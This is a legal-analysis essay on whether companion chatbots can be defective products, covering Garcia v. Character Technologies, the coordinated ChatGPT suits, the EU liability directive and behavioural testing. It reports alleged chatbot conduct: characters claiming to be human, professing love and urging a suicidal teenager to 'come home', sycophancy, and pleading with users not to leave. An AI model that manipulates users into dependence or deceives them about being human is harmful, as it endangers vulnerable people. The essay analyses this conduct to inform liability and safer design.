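Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025). At that stage a judge assumes the claimant's alleged facts are true and decides whether they would support a claim, so the court made no findings about what happened.

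Garcia alleged that Sewell began using the Character.AI app in April 2023, when he was 14. The app was then rated suitable for ages 12 and over. He talked mostly to characters from the television series *Game of Thrones*, and one of them, Daenerys Targaryen, said it loved him and asked him to stay faithful to it. Within a couple of months he was spending more time alone in his room and had left his school's basketball team. He wrote in a journal that he couldn't go a day without the character. A therapist who didn't know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media.

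In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found the phone and told the character that he would come home to it. The character asked him to come as soon as possible. He died by suicide shortly afterwards.

Garcia also described how the app worked. Its characters stuttered, wrote "uhm", and showed the dots that indicate someone is typing. When asked, many insisted that they were real people. Users could write their own characters, but these relied mainly on the company's programming and training data.

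The company argued that it provided a service, and strict liability applies only to products. Section 402A doesn't define a product, but the examples in its comments are physical things such as a car and a chair. Courts have generally refused to extend the word to ideas. Judge Anne Conway cited cases in which parents had blamed a violent video game or *Dungeons & Dragons* for a death and lost for this reason. But she also cited a Florida case in which a Lyft driver hit someone, allegedly because the Lyft app had distracted him. That court treated the app as a product because the complaint concerned how it worked, not any idea it conveyed.

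Conway drew the same line. She treated Character.AI as a product where Garcia's claims concerned flaws in the app's design, but not where they concerned "ideas or expressions within the app". Conway classed four complaints as being about design: the app didn't confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems, didn't let them exclude indecent content, and had characters programmed with human mannerisms. She classed the sexual content of the conversations and the characters' remarks about suicide as ideas or expressions.

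Conway added that the conversations could harm Sewell only because of the alleged design defects. This reasoning could turn almost any complaint about words into a complaint about design, since a chatbot can produce a harmful sentence only if its design allows it. It is also unclear why human mannerisms such as "uhm" belong with age checks and not with the remarks about suicide, since the model writes them as text too. Yet when she discussed whether Google had supplied a defective component, she again treated the language model's human-like nature as the alleged defect. If other judges agree with her about mannerisms, much relational behaviour could count as design.

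The defendants' other main argument was that users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's words. Conway accepted that a company can defend its users' rights, much as a beer seller once did for young men whom Oklahoma had barred from buying beer. But she was "not prepared" to hold, at that stage, that the words were speech. She relied on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who wondered whether a platform's owners make an expressive choice when they hand a decision to an AI system.

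Conway dismissed only one of Garcia's claims in full, intentional infliction of emotional distress. That claim requires intentional or reckless conduct that is outrageous, which in Florida typically means offensive physical contact, and the conduct must be directed at the person suing or happen in their presence. Sewell interacted with the characters only through a screen, and his mother didn't know about it. Since a chatbot can't touch anyone, a company could set out to make children dependent and still defeat this claim in Florida. The claims for defects, negligence, failure to warn and deceptive practices went ahead without proof of any bad motive.

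Conway later refused to let the defendants appeal early (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). The case settled in January 2026, so no appellate court has reviewed the order (*The Listener's First Amendment*). No jury decided whether the app was defective. The order remains one trial judge's view of a complaint, and other courts can cite it but don't have to follow it.

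### Is a learned way of speaking design or expression?

In the federal litigation over social media addiction, another judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had already used a different test. She considered whether fixing a feature would change what a platform can publish. Courthouse News reports that she let claims about tools for limiting screen time go ahead because such tools wouldn't change that, but treated the timing of some notifications as protected.

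Extending her question to chatbots gives different answers from Conway's for some of the features in *Garcia*:

| Feature | Conway's classification | Would a fix change what the chatbot says? |
|---|---|---|
| No age check | Design | No |
| No way to report problems | Design | No |
| No filter for indecent content | Design | Yes, for users who turn it on |
| Human mannerisms | Design | Yes |
| Remarks about suicide | Ideas or expressions | Yes |

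A chatbot's plea for the user to stay belongs in the same category as the mannerisms. The company can remove it only by changing the model's words, so it could count as design under Conway's approach but as expression under Rogers's.

Claimants can argue that the plea is a matter of design because nobody at the company wrote it, read it or meant anything by it. The company created a tendency that shows up across millions of conversations, and a claimant can challenge that tendency as a defect, like a car's pull to the left. The family suing Google over the suicide of a Gemini user go furthest, arguing that the chatbot's outputs "are not speech at all", according to MLex's *Google can't hide behind First Amendment in suicide case, US plaintiffs argue* (2026).

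Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, thinks that last claim is plainly wrong, because speech is stringing words together. A court could reasonably ask who is speaking, but not whether there is speech. Goldman also calls the line between the app's defects and its expression illusory, since nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does. A chatbot's plea to stay supports this, because it keeps the user in the conversation only if the user understands it.

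Goldman also objected that courts can't constitutionally make an app check ages, so an app can't be defective for failing to do so. The Supreme Court weakened this objection about a month after Conway's order by upholding a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to verify visitors' ages.

Companies can also claim a chatbot's words as their own speech. Barthold (2026) argues in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* that firms make protected editorial choices when they select training data, set a model's objectives and shape its guardrails. The argument builds on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court recognised such protection for social media companies that moderate posts. According to Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation*, a court later hearing a case against Meta pointed out that *Moody*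 did not address the "very different question" of liability for harm from design features.

Barthold's argument works best for companies that intended their chatbots' behaviour. The company in Case D decided that its companion should cling, and can call that an artistic decision about a character. The company in Case B never chose the clinging, which came from users' ratings, so it has much less of a message to protect. A free-speech defence based on editorial choice would therefore favour the deliberate company over the careless one, the opposite of what judging by intent would do.

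The defence used in *Garcia* avoids this result because users can have a right to receive words that nobody chose. Goldman suggests the defence is also tactical, because a company that claims to be the speaker may find it harder to deny responsibility in, for example, a defamation case. But Goldman is uneasy about celebrating a listener's right to receive words when the listener was allegedly addicted to them.

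Free-speech advocates worry most that if a legislature or a jury may treat a chatbot's manner as a defect, it might do the same with the chatbot's opinions. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* quotes an advocate, Branum, who fears that a government could then limit chatbots to saying that there are only two genders. Branum compares chatbots to violent video games, which the Supreme Court protected in 2011. In the same article, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh disputes that emotional manipulation sets chatbots apart. The Free Speech Center's *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI?* predicts that under broad liability, developers would restrict whatever might get them sued, including some of the information that users find most useful. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, concludes that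 many outputs are protected speech.

These arguments persuade me that a plea to stay is expression, but they don't show that the company can't be liable for it. American courts hold people liable for words in fraud and defamation cases, and *The Listener's First Amendment* describes *Walters*, in which a court applied ordinary defamation law to a chatbot's output. The test should be whether liability would favour some ideas over others. People can object to a chatbot that pressures users when they try to leave, or that tells a sincere questioner it is human, without disagreeing with any opinion. Objecting to a chatbot's affection or human-like style comes closer to telling novelists how their characters may talk. If courts reason this way, claims about missing age checks will be the safest, claims about pleas to stay will have a reasonable chance, and claims about warmth alone will usually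 fail.

### The coordinated cases against OpenAI

California courts may be the first to fully answer when a chatbot's design counts as defective. In November 2025, lawyers for injured users and bereaved families asked for a single judge to handle their suits against OpenAI. On 3 February 2026, a judge granted the request for twelve cases, over the objection of the Raines. The proceeding is titled *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, JCCP 5431 (San Francisco County Superior Court, 2026).

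The lawyers alleged in their petition that ChatGPT fostered dependency through five features: a memory that stored intimate details, human-like mannerisms, heightened sycophancy, a tendency to prolong conversations, and constant availability. Memory and availability would count as design almost anywhere, but the other three are mostly about how the model talks.

OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its filings, according to the National Law Review. California's trial courts disagree about whether that description would help OpenAI against a product defect claim. In 2023 the Los Angeles County Superior Court ruled in *Social Media Cases* that social media platforms are not products, which is why *K.G.M. v. Meta* went to the jury on negligence. The judge rejected both of California's defect tests because everyone uses social media differently, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform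 is the product*. But a court hearing a case about drug sales on Snapchat called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and let the claims continue.

Google's lawyers say in the Gemini case that "dynamic outputs" are unsuitable targets for product liability (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026). A similar argument about social media is that people use it in different ways. SCOCAblog has a good answer, which is that a hammer is a product whether its owner builds a house with it or hangs a picture. Although the argument at first looks stronger for chatbots, because each reply is written for one user, the similar scores that Singh and colleagues found among each company's models point to a shared property of the kind a court could call a design.

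Engineers also can't trace a reply to any particular piece of programming. The National Law Review quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on how opaque these systems are, and suggests that they may not fit the usual analysis of design defects. But a company can often reduce a behaviour without knowing exactly what produces it, as xAI did with Grok. A claimant could challenge the choice of reward signal, or the decision to release a version that showed clingy behaviour, without explaining why the model produced any particular sentence. The opacity also weakens the free-speech defence, because it is hard to argue that a company chose to express something if it can't explain why the model wrote it.

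OpenAI may also invoke Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. This protection fits a chatbot badly because OpenAI's own model generates the replies.

The February order froze any challenge to the complaints until a trial judge took over. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law announced three more suits that it expected to join the proceeding. One concerns a 15-year-old who died by suicide after three months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT and who, according to the complaint, had no history of mental illness. At that point, there was still no reported ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product or whether its design is defective.

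If the court decides that ChatGPT is a service, the families can still sue for negligence, as K.G.M. did. They would then have to prove that OpenAI was careless, and OpenAI would no longer have to justify its design under *Barker*.

### The European Union's new directive

European lawmakers have settled the argument over whether software is a product or a service. Directive 2024/2853 on liability for defective products covers software, and its introductory text mentions AI systems and software supplied through the cloud. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still governs older ones. A substantially modified product counts as newly placed on the market, so a substantial update after that date would bring an older chatbot under the new rules.

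The member states have until the same date to write the directive into their own law. Injured users need that national law because they can't sue a private company directly under a directive. If a country is late, its courts have to interpret its existing law in line with the new rules as far as its wording allows.

A product is defective under Article 7 if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or the safety that the law requires. This resembles the American consumer-expectation test, but the standard is what people have a right to expect, so a company couldn't defend begging by showing that every companion chatbot does it. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable use, the needs of its intended users, and its ability to keep learning after release. The introductory text adds that a maker whose product can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that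 behaviour causes, a rule that closely fits Case B. Unlike the Restatement Third, the directive doesn't require the claimant to prove a reasonable alternative design.

The directive also covers "medically recognised damage to psychological health". Under section 402A, a seller is liable only for physical harm, so the woman with the companion app could sue only because she broke her leg. In Europe she could sue over diagnosed depression even if she had never crashed. Loneliness or a lost friendship would not be enough unless it led to a recognised condition.

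She would normally have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but Article 10 allows her some shortcuts. The court presumes a defect in any of these situations:

- The company fails to hand over relevant evidence that the court has ordered it to disclose.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

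If the technical complexity of the case makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court will then presume it. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. Under the introductory text, someone suing over an AI system doesn't have to explain how the system's workings make the case hard to prove, which would help when the model's own developers can't fully explain it.

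The presumptions help least in proving what caused a harm like depression, which is the most disputed question here. A court may presume that a proven defect caused damage typical of it, but depression has many causes, and a company could show that the woman was already depressed when she downloaded the app.

European law also keeps the distinction between design and expression. The directive's introductory text excludes information, such as the content of e-books, from the meaning of "product". In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that an Austrian newspaper wasn't a defective product even though its health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A chatbot company will argue that its model's replies are like that column. The comparison is reasonable when a reply gets a fact wrong. It is weaker for a companion chatbot that pleads with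 its users every night, because its software produces the pleas repeatedly as part of how it works, whereas the newspaper printed one mistaken sentence.

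## Showing that a safer design was available

The woman whose companion app begs her to stay every night could propose an obvious alternative: the same companion, but one that says goodnight back. Her argument needs four premises:

1. There was a specific alternative. "A less manipulative app" is too vague, but an expert can describe and test "the same app, trained to accept a goodbye".
2. The company could have built it with the knowledge and tools it had when it supplied her version.
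3. It would have reduced her harm, because she would probably have gone to bed early enough to drive safely.
4. It would not have cost too much, either in money or in usefulness to other people.

Where courts follow the Restatement (Third), she has to prove all of this. She doesn't need a prototype, because under an official comment, expert testimony that the company could practically have adopted the design can be enough. California's risk-benefit test puts most of the burden on the company, which would need evidence for any claim that a gentler companion was impossible or would have driven users away. Under a consumer-expectation test, she doesn't have to show that a safer design was available, although jurors may find it easier to call a design unsafe once they have seen a safer one.

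A competitor's product can help support several of the premises. De Freitas and colleagues found no manipulative responses to goodbyes in Flourish, so by May 2025 at least one company was offering a chatbot that let people leave without manipulating them. But Flourish is a well-being app, and the maker of the woman's app would reply that it wouldn't satisfy people who want an AI boyfriend.

### Retraining and new instructions

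The most thorough alternative is to change what the company rewards in training, for example by giving less weight to users' ratings or penalising the model for objecting when someone leaves. Anyone harmed by the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 would have very strong evidence that a safer design was feasible, because a safer version already existed and OpenAI restored it in about a day.

That version is less useful to people who were harmed at other times. Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal, died by suicide on 2 July 2025, two months after OpenAI withdrew the update. In her *Complaint* against OpenAI, Kristie Carrier (2026) alleges that ChatGPT had become her daughter's confidant and ended every message with an invitation to keep talking. Her lawyers need an alternative to the ordinary GPT-4o, not just to the withdrawn update.

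A cheaper option is to change the chatbot's instructions. In a few minutes, a company can add an instruction to accept goodbyes or delete one to act jealous. It is therefore easy to prove that the change was feasible, but not that it would have worked. OpenAI tried new instructions on the sycophantic GPT-4o before withdrawing it, which suggests that the instructions hadn't solved the problem.

### Memory, personas and breaks

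In *Designing Technology Remedies*, Chapman, Cooper and colleagues (2026) reviewed nearly 100 settlements, court orders and similar remedies to work out what courts could require of social media and chatbot companies. Three of them are also lawyers for Kristie Carrier, so their recommendations partly reflect what claimants want. They suggest limits on how a chatbot stores and uses memories and, for minors, a default version without features that mimic humans. They argue that defaults matter because most people keep the settings they are given instead of turning on protective features themselves.

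Carrier alleges that ChatGPT's memory was on by default, that Alice never changed the setting, and that ChatGPT used what it had stored about her relationships and insecurities to make itself seem irreplaceable. There is little evidence that less memory would have helped. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, access to earlier chats did not change how engaging people found the model.

Removing memory could also remove a protection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, describes a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations, because a user's danger may not be clear from any single message. Carrier herself complains that OpenAI failed to act on what its systems had recorded about Alice. A better design might use memory to recognise a crisis but not to build intimacy, though an expert would find it harder to prove that a company could have built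 it in 2025.

Limits on personas are more straightforward. A company can decline to offer possessive characters, or offer them only to adults who ask. In an October 2025 post that the Raines reproduce, Sam Altman proposed a version of this for ChatGPT, which would act like a friend "but only if you want it". An opt-in rule would protect people who start using a chatbot for homework and drift into a relationship with it, but not people who seek out such a relationship.

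OpenAI has also added reminders to take a break during long sessions. These barely inconvenience users, but are easy to dismiss. A fixed limit would be harder to ignore, and a settlement with the e-cigarette company JUUL set a precedent by capping how much customers could buy. A limit of one hour a night might have helped the woman get to bed. But it would also cut off the widower who enjoys a long evening chat, and it wouldn't help the student, who needs only ten minutes to have the chatbot settle her quarrels.

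### Age restrictions

In October 2025, 20 months after Sewell Setzer's death, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat with its characters for users under 18 by 25 November, starting with a limit of two hours a day. This is strong evidence that a company built around such chats can operate without offering them to children.

An age restriction reduces harm to a child only if it identifies the child as a minor. According to Chapman and colleagues, software that estimates age from a face has trouble telling a 12-year-old from a 13-year-old, checks based on identity documents exclude people who have none, and some minors will get around any system. The Raines want OpenAI to verify every user's age and require parental consent for minors. They would have to show that this would have helped Adam, who was 16 and started out by asking about geometry and chemistry, a use many parents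 would have agreed to. The Raines also ask for alerts to parents when a child mentions suicide, which seem more likely to have made a difference in Adam's case.

A less drastic alternative is to let teenagers use the chatbot but change how it treats them. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra not to engage in romantic role-play with users who appear to be under 18, or present itself to them as a substitute for real relationships. The model is not supposed to encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age.

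OpenAI could argue that this wasn't feasible when Adam was using ChatGPT. In December 2025 it was still in the early stages of introducing age-prediction software, according to its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), and it didn't publish tests designed for under-18s until August 2026. But it could have asked users for proof of age without any new technology, and nothing prevented it from training the model not to encourage dependence in users of any age.

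### Ending or redirecting a conversation

The Raines mainly argue that ChatGPT should have stopped discussing suicide with Adam. They say this was clearly feasible, because ChatGPT had previously refused such conversations and still refused requests that would infringe copyright. They also allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90% confidence, but that OpenAI did not end the conversations or alert his parents.

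The Raines put the system's accuracy at up to 99.8%. Even so, ending a conversation at the first flag would be a poor design. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If a detector caught 99.8% of those and wrongly flagged 0.2% of the rest, about four in five of its flags would be wrong. Repeated flags are much more reliable. At that error rate, ten thousand ordinary messages would produce about 20 false flags, so 377 from one user would be hard to attribute to error unless he was, for example, writing a novel about suicide.

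The complaints differ about how ChatGPT used to respond. The Raines say it refused outright, with replies such as "I can't answer that", until OpenAI changed this in May 2024. Carrier describes a kinder response in March 2024, when Alice asked how to deal with suicidal thoughts and ChatGPT encouraged her to contact someone she trusted, call a helpline, consider therapy and make a safety plan. If both accounts are right, the earlier ChatGPT refused some requests and answered others well, which is a better alternative than refusing every request.

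Alice's experience doesn't prove that the earlier version would have saved her. By 2025 she was more attached to ChatGPT and in a worse state. According to her mother, GPT-4o was also still encouraging her to seek human connection in January 2025, so the change of model can't fully explain what happened.

Redirecting can also mean handing the conversation to another model. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) set out a plan to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they reply. Whether this helps depends on how good the standard model is. In difficult conversations about emotional reliance, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that the August version of the standard GPT-5 replied acceptably 69% of the time, against 81% for its reasoning counterpart. The standard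 model scored 99% after OpenAI retrained it in October, so on this test, redirecting people from it to that reasoning model would have led to fewer acceptable replies.

Most of the alternative designs the two families describe concern how a chatbot responds in a crisis. A jury could accept them and find ChatGPT defective without deciding anything about relational behaviour. To show that the relationship itself was a defect, the families would need to describe an equally helpful ChatGPT that doesn't present itself as a confidant. OpenAI's later models are the obvious place to look for one.

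### OpenAI's later models

On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model after months of work with more than 170 clinicians. One aim was to improve its responses to emotional reliance, by which OpenAI means signs such as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of the user's relationships, well-being or obligations. OpenAI published three results:

- In real use, replies that fell short of its guidelines on emotional reliance became about 80% less common than with the August version of GPT-5.
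- On more than 1,000 difficult conversations, automated graders found that the new model followed the guidelines 97% of the time, against 50% for the August version.
- Clinicians who reviewed replies to difficult conversations found 42% fewer undesirable ones than with GPT-4o, in a sample of 507.

The automated test implies a 94% fall in failures, more than double the reduction that clinicians found. The clinicians compared the new model with a different predecessor. Replies are also hard to judge, and clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time across the sensitive topics that OpenAI studied.

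OpenAI wrote the guidelines, trained the model to follow them and reported how well the model did. It also picked test conversations that were likely to produce bad replies, so the 50% does not apply to ordinary use. It published only the relative improvement for real use, although it estimated that just 0.03% of messages show signs of heightened attachment. None of the figures shows that anyone became less dependent.

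They are still good evidence that OpenAI could make a ChatGPT that encouraged dependence less. They are weaker evidence of what it could have done before Adam died in April or Alice in July, because the new model was a version of GPT-5, which came out in August. The families can answer that companies had been training models on examples of good replies for years, and that OpenAI had not made this a priority. In August OpenAI described GPT-5 as a meaningful improvement in avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance, but that version later failed half of the October test.

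Later system cards complicate the picture:

| Published | Test | Share of replies that passed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Difficult conversations | GPT-5 (August) 50.7%, GPT-5 (October) 97.6% |
| November 2025 | Difficult conversations | GPT-5 (August) 68.8%, GPT-5 (October) 98.6%, GPT-5.1 Instant 94.5% |
| July 2026 | Long chats with simulated users | GPT-5.1 85.7%, GPT-5.2 95.3%, GPT-5.4 98.5%, GPT-5.5 91.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol 95.3% |

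The October scores come from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) and the July scores from its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The August version of GPT-5 scored 18 points higher in November than in October, presumably because OpenAI had changed the test, as it had warned it might. Scores from different rows are therefore not comparable.

Within a row, newer models are not always better. GPT-5.1 Instant failed about four times as often as the model it replaced, and GPT-5.5 failed nearly six times as often as GPT-5.4. Such setbacks could help a claimant more than any improvement. Someone harmed by GPT-5.5 could name GPT-5.4 as the alternative, and OpenAI couldn't call it impossible to build because it had already built it. OpenAI could reply that GPT-5.5 was more useful in other ways, and that the tests used recent versions of both models, which may differ slightly from the ones it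 first released.

The scores are also an imperfect guide to real use. GPT-5.1's reasoning version did slightly worse than its predecessor on the November test but better in early trials with real users, and OpenAI had high statistical confidence in that improvement.

### Later improvements as evidence in court

American courts often keep a company's later improvements from the jury, even though such changes seem like ideal proof that a safer design was available. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, a claimant can't prove negligence, a defective design or the need for a warning by pointing to later measures that would have made the injury less likely. This is largely because companies might hesitate to make a product safer if every improvement counted as an admission. A judge may still admit the evidence for another purpose, such as proving that a precaution was feasible, if the company disputes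 that. In a federal trial, OpenAI might therefore keep out evidence of its October update by conceding that it could have trained GPT-4o in the same way, and arguing only about whether this would have helped.

California law is more favourable to claimants in strict liability cases. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), a man injured in an off-road vehicle blamed its aluminium gearbox. The company later switched to iron, and the state's Supreme Court let the jury hear about the change. California doesn't allow evidence of later improvements as proof of negligence, but the court held that this rule doesn't extend to strict liability. It reasoned that a mass producer wouldn't leave a dangerous product unchanged, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep evidence of an improvement out of one trial.

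Jurors in the coordinated San Francisco cases could therefore consider the October update when deciding whether GPT-4o's design was defective, but not as proof that OpenAI was negligent. If the court rules that ChatGPT is a service and only the negligence claims survive, the families will lose most of the benefit of *Ault*.

Rule 407 applies only to changes that a company makes after the injury. OpenAI updates ChatGPT so often that nearly every update comes after some users' injuries and before others'. The October update came after both Adam's and Alice's deaths, so the rule applies to it in their cases. But a person harmed by GPT-4o in December 2025 could present it as a safer design that OpenAI already had. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update after Adam's death but before Alice's, so Rule 407 wouldn't exclude the withdrawal from a case like hers.

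### A worked example

Suppose a companion app has a million users, and 4,000 of them become seriously dependent in a year. Under a gentler design, only 3,000 would. If each case does $5,000 worth of harm, the gentler design would prevent $5 million of harm. It would cost $3.5 million in engineering and lost usefulness, so it would be worth adopting.

In general, the alternative is worth adopting if

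*N* × *d* × *h* > *C*,

where *N* is the number of users, *d* is the reduction in the share who become dependent, *h* is the harm per case and *C* is the cost. Here the company breaks even at 700 cases, which is a reduction of 0.07 percentage points.

| Reduction in dependence | Cases avoided | Harm prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $0 | −$3.5 million |
| 0.05 points | 500 | $2.5 million | −$1 million |
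| 0.07 points | 700 | $3.5 million | $0 |
| 0.10 points | 1,000 | $5 million | $1.5 million |
| 0.32 points | 3,200 | $16 million | $12.5 million |

Nobody has measured *d* for a real chatbot. The first row applies if users are just as likely to become dependent on a chatbot that behaves better, and the last row applies if dependence falls by 80%, as OpenAI's undesired replies did. OpenAI's figures are compatible with either case, and the small difference between 0.05 and 0.10 points changes the verdict.

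The evidence doesn't show whether the reduction is above or below 0.07 points, so the outcome may depend on who has the burden of proof. A claimant who has to prove that the gentler design was worth its cost will lose. In California, once she has shown that the clinging harmed her, the company has to prove that the gentler design wasn't worth its cost, so the company could lose instead.

Chapman and colleagues recommend that courts require "universal-holdout" experiments, in which a company keeps a randomly chosen group of users off a new feature and compares them with everyone else. If the company also surveyed both groups about dependence, it could estimate *d* for its own product.

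The cost is uncertain too. The example's $3.5 million is only $3.50 per user. If users valued the lost warmth at $2 more each than the company had assumed, the cost would rise to $5.5 million and the gentler design would no longer be worth it. Engineering costs matter less for a large company because it can spread them over more users.

The $5,000 figure averages mild cases with ones that ruined people's lives, and it leaves out any harm to their families. American regulators typically value preventing a death at more than $10 million, so preventing one suicide a year would be enough to justify the gentler design. Adding up the totals also treats a small loss of fun for a million people as interchangeable with serious harm to a few hundred, which many people would reject.

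Companies have reason to be nervous about comparing the cost of a safer design with the harm it would prevent. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeals court upheld punitive damages over the fuel tank of the Ford Pinto, partly because managers had weighed the cost of repairs against people's lives and limbs. The risk-benefit test requires the same kind of comparison, but the court objected to Ford's decision to leave a known danger in place to save money. A company that made the comparison and then adopted the safer design would have little to fear.

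### Whether an alternative needs a line of code

National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts that developers may also counter arguments about alternative designs by saying that a reply is hard to trace to particular code. A chatbot's critics can't point to a specific part they would have changed, as a carmaker's critics can.

An expert witness could compare two whole versions of a chatbot by having each write replies at the same points in the claimant's chat history. OpenAI says it did something similar before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol. It took real conversations with GPT-5.5, removed the last reply and had the new model write its own. If the existing version begged the claimant to stay in 300 of 1,000 attempts and the alternative did so in 10, the jury would have a fair idea of what difference the design made, even if nobody could explain why either version gave a particular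 reply.

The expert couldn't show how the user would have answered the other version. The replay also starts from a history that the clingy version helped to create. A gentler model given a year of pleading in its chat history may continue it, though it might never have started pleading if it had been used from the beginning. Replaying only the last night could therefore make the alternative look worse than it was. Claimants would also need the company to preserve old versions, which a court can order.

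Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, which Carrier cites, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The claimant still has to prove that the design was defective.

### Colder models and lost companions

Lonely users may be worse off with a more reserved chatbot, which matters because under the Restatement (Third) an alternative design doesn't count if it would introduce dangers as great as those it removes. Altman conceded in the October 2025 post that tighter restrictions had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems".

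But a design that encourages dependence less can still be warm. In OpenAI's example, the retrained model tells a user who prefers talking to AI that it is glad they enjoy talking and is there "to add to the good things people give you, not replace them". It then asks what makes these conversations feel easier. Kirk and colleagues' participants never found warm models more helpful than cold ones, so even a noticeable loss of warmth may make little difference to the average user.

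Other safeguards also seem to do little to reduce a chatbot's usefulness. When OpenAI gave ChatGPT summaries of earlier warning signs about self-harm or violence, testers had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without them. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than earlier models while refusing fewer harmless ones.

None of this shows how the safer design would affect someone who has nobody else. Advice to spend time with friends may sound like a rejection to a person without any. A company that relies on this objection should test both versions with isolated users, because results for the average user won't show whether it is right.

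Changing an existing companion can itself harm users. In February 2023 Replika removed erotic role-play, and many users said their companions had become cold or were no longer the same person. Moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention services. The next month, the company restored the feature for people who had joined before the change. Users protested in a similar way when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, and within days the company brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, some users grieved for it as they would for a friend or partner.

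Users' grief at losing a feature is a good reason to be careful about remedies, but a poor defence of the original design. A defect case compares two products that the company could have supplied in the first place. If Replika had never offered erotic role-play, nobody would have grieved over losing it. If a company could cite its users' attachment to justify a clingy design, its defence would be stronger the more attached it had made them.

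A court or regulator that orders a change has to consider users who are already attached to the chatbot. It could require the company to give new users the safer version immediately, and to give existing users notice, a gradual transition and a way to keep their old conversations. Users in danger may need a faster change, and the company would have to judge who they are.

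## What behavioural tests can prove about intent, defect and harm

Behavioural evaluations put a chatbot through preset or simulated conversations and score its replies. In a dispute, someone will want to use the scores as evidence for a further claim, such as that the company wanted its chatbot to cling to users, that the design was defective or that the clinging hurt a user. The same score can be strong evidence for one of these claims and very weak evidence for another.

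### Intent

A behavioural test cannot reveal a company's motive. If an app responds to 40% of goodbyes by begging the user to stay, its maker may have wanted that, tolerated it or never noticed. The result becomes evidence about the company's state of mind once someone there has seen it. Suppose a tester emails the 40% figure in March to the manager who approves releases, and the manager releases the app unchanged in April. That is good evidence of knowledge or conscious disregard. If an expert first runs the test two years later for a lawsuit, the result shows only what the company could have found out, which supports a claim of negligence.

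A company may also cite its own clean test results to show good faith. Their value depends on what the company tested and how much. OpenAI's automated tests of the April 2025 GPT-4o update looked good partly because none of them tracked sycophancy. Even if a behaviour never appears in 1,000 independent conversations, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%.

Testers can learn more about what the company asked for by running the chatbot with and without its system prompt. Suppose again that the app begs at 40% of goodbyes:

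| Begging without the instructions | Begging with them | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | The instructions cause most of the begging |
| 40% | 40% | The begging comes from training |
| 60% | 40% | The instructions reduce the begging, so someone probably knew about it |

When somebody has written instructions that produce the behaviour, their wording still matters. Someone who writes "Never let the user leave" is asking the chatbot to beg, while someone who writes "be affectionate" might cause begging by accident. Testers can find out which line is responsible by removing one at a time.

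The second result doesn't clear the company, which may have trained the model to cling. If the company kept copies of the model from each stage of training, a tester could find the stage where the begging began. Even if begging jumped when the company started rewarding user ratings, that wouldn't prove that anyone expected it to. The third result helps both sides, because the company tried to reduce the problem but probably knew that some of it remained.

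Outsiders can rarely make this comparison, because they can't remove an app's instructions. Some companies sell developers access to the underlying model, but it may not be the version the app uses.

A court may not allow an expert to testify about what a company intended. In the Los Angeles social media litigation, Judge Carolyn Kuhl barred the claimants' experts from discussing the companies' intentions, according to Bloomberg Government's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial* (2025). An expert on chatbots could still present the rates of behaviour measured in tests, and the claimant's lawyers could present the company's emails alongside them and let the jury decide what the company intended.

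### Defect

The most useful test for a defect claim compares the chatbot the company sold with an alternative version. An expert gives both the same character, instructions, stored memories and opening messages, then counts how often each one tries to keep the user from leaving when they say goodbye. If the sold version does this at 8% of goodbyes and the alternative at 5%, a less clingy design was possible, as long as the company could have built it at the time.

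The expert should also use these conversations to check what the alternative loses. A companion that clings less because it barely speaks isn't a reasonable alternative design. Testers can measure whether the alternative still remembers the user's news or gives sensible advice, but they need real users to find out how much people would miss the old manner. They also need to ask people, for example in a survey, to find out what an ordinary consumer expects.

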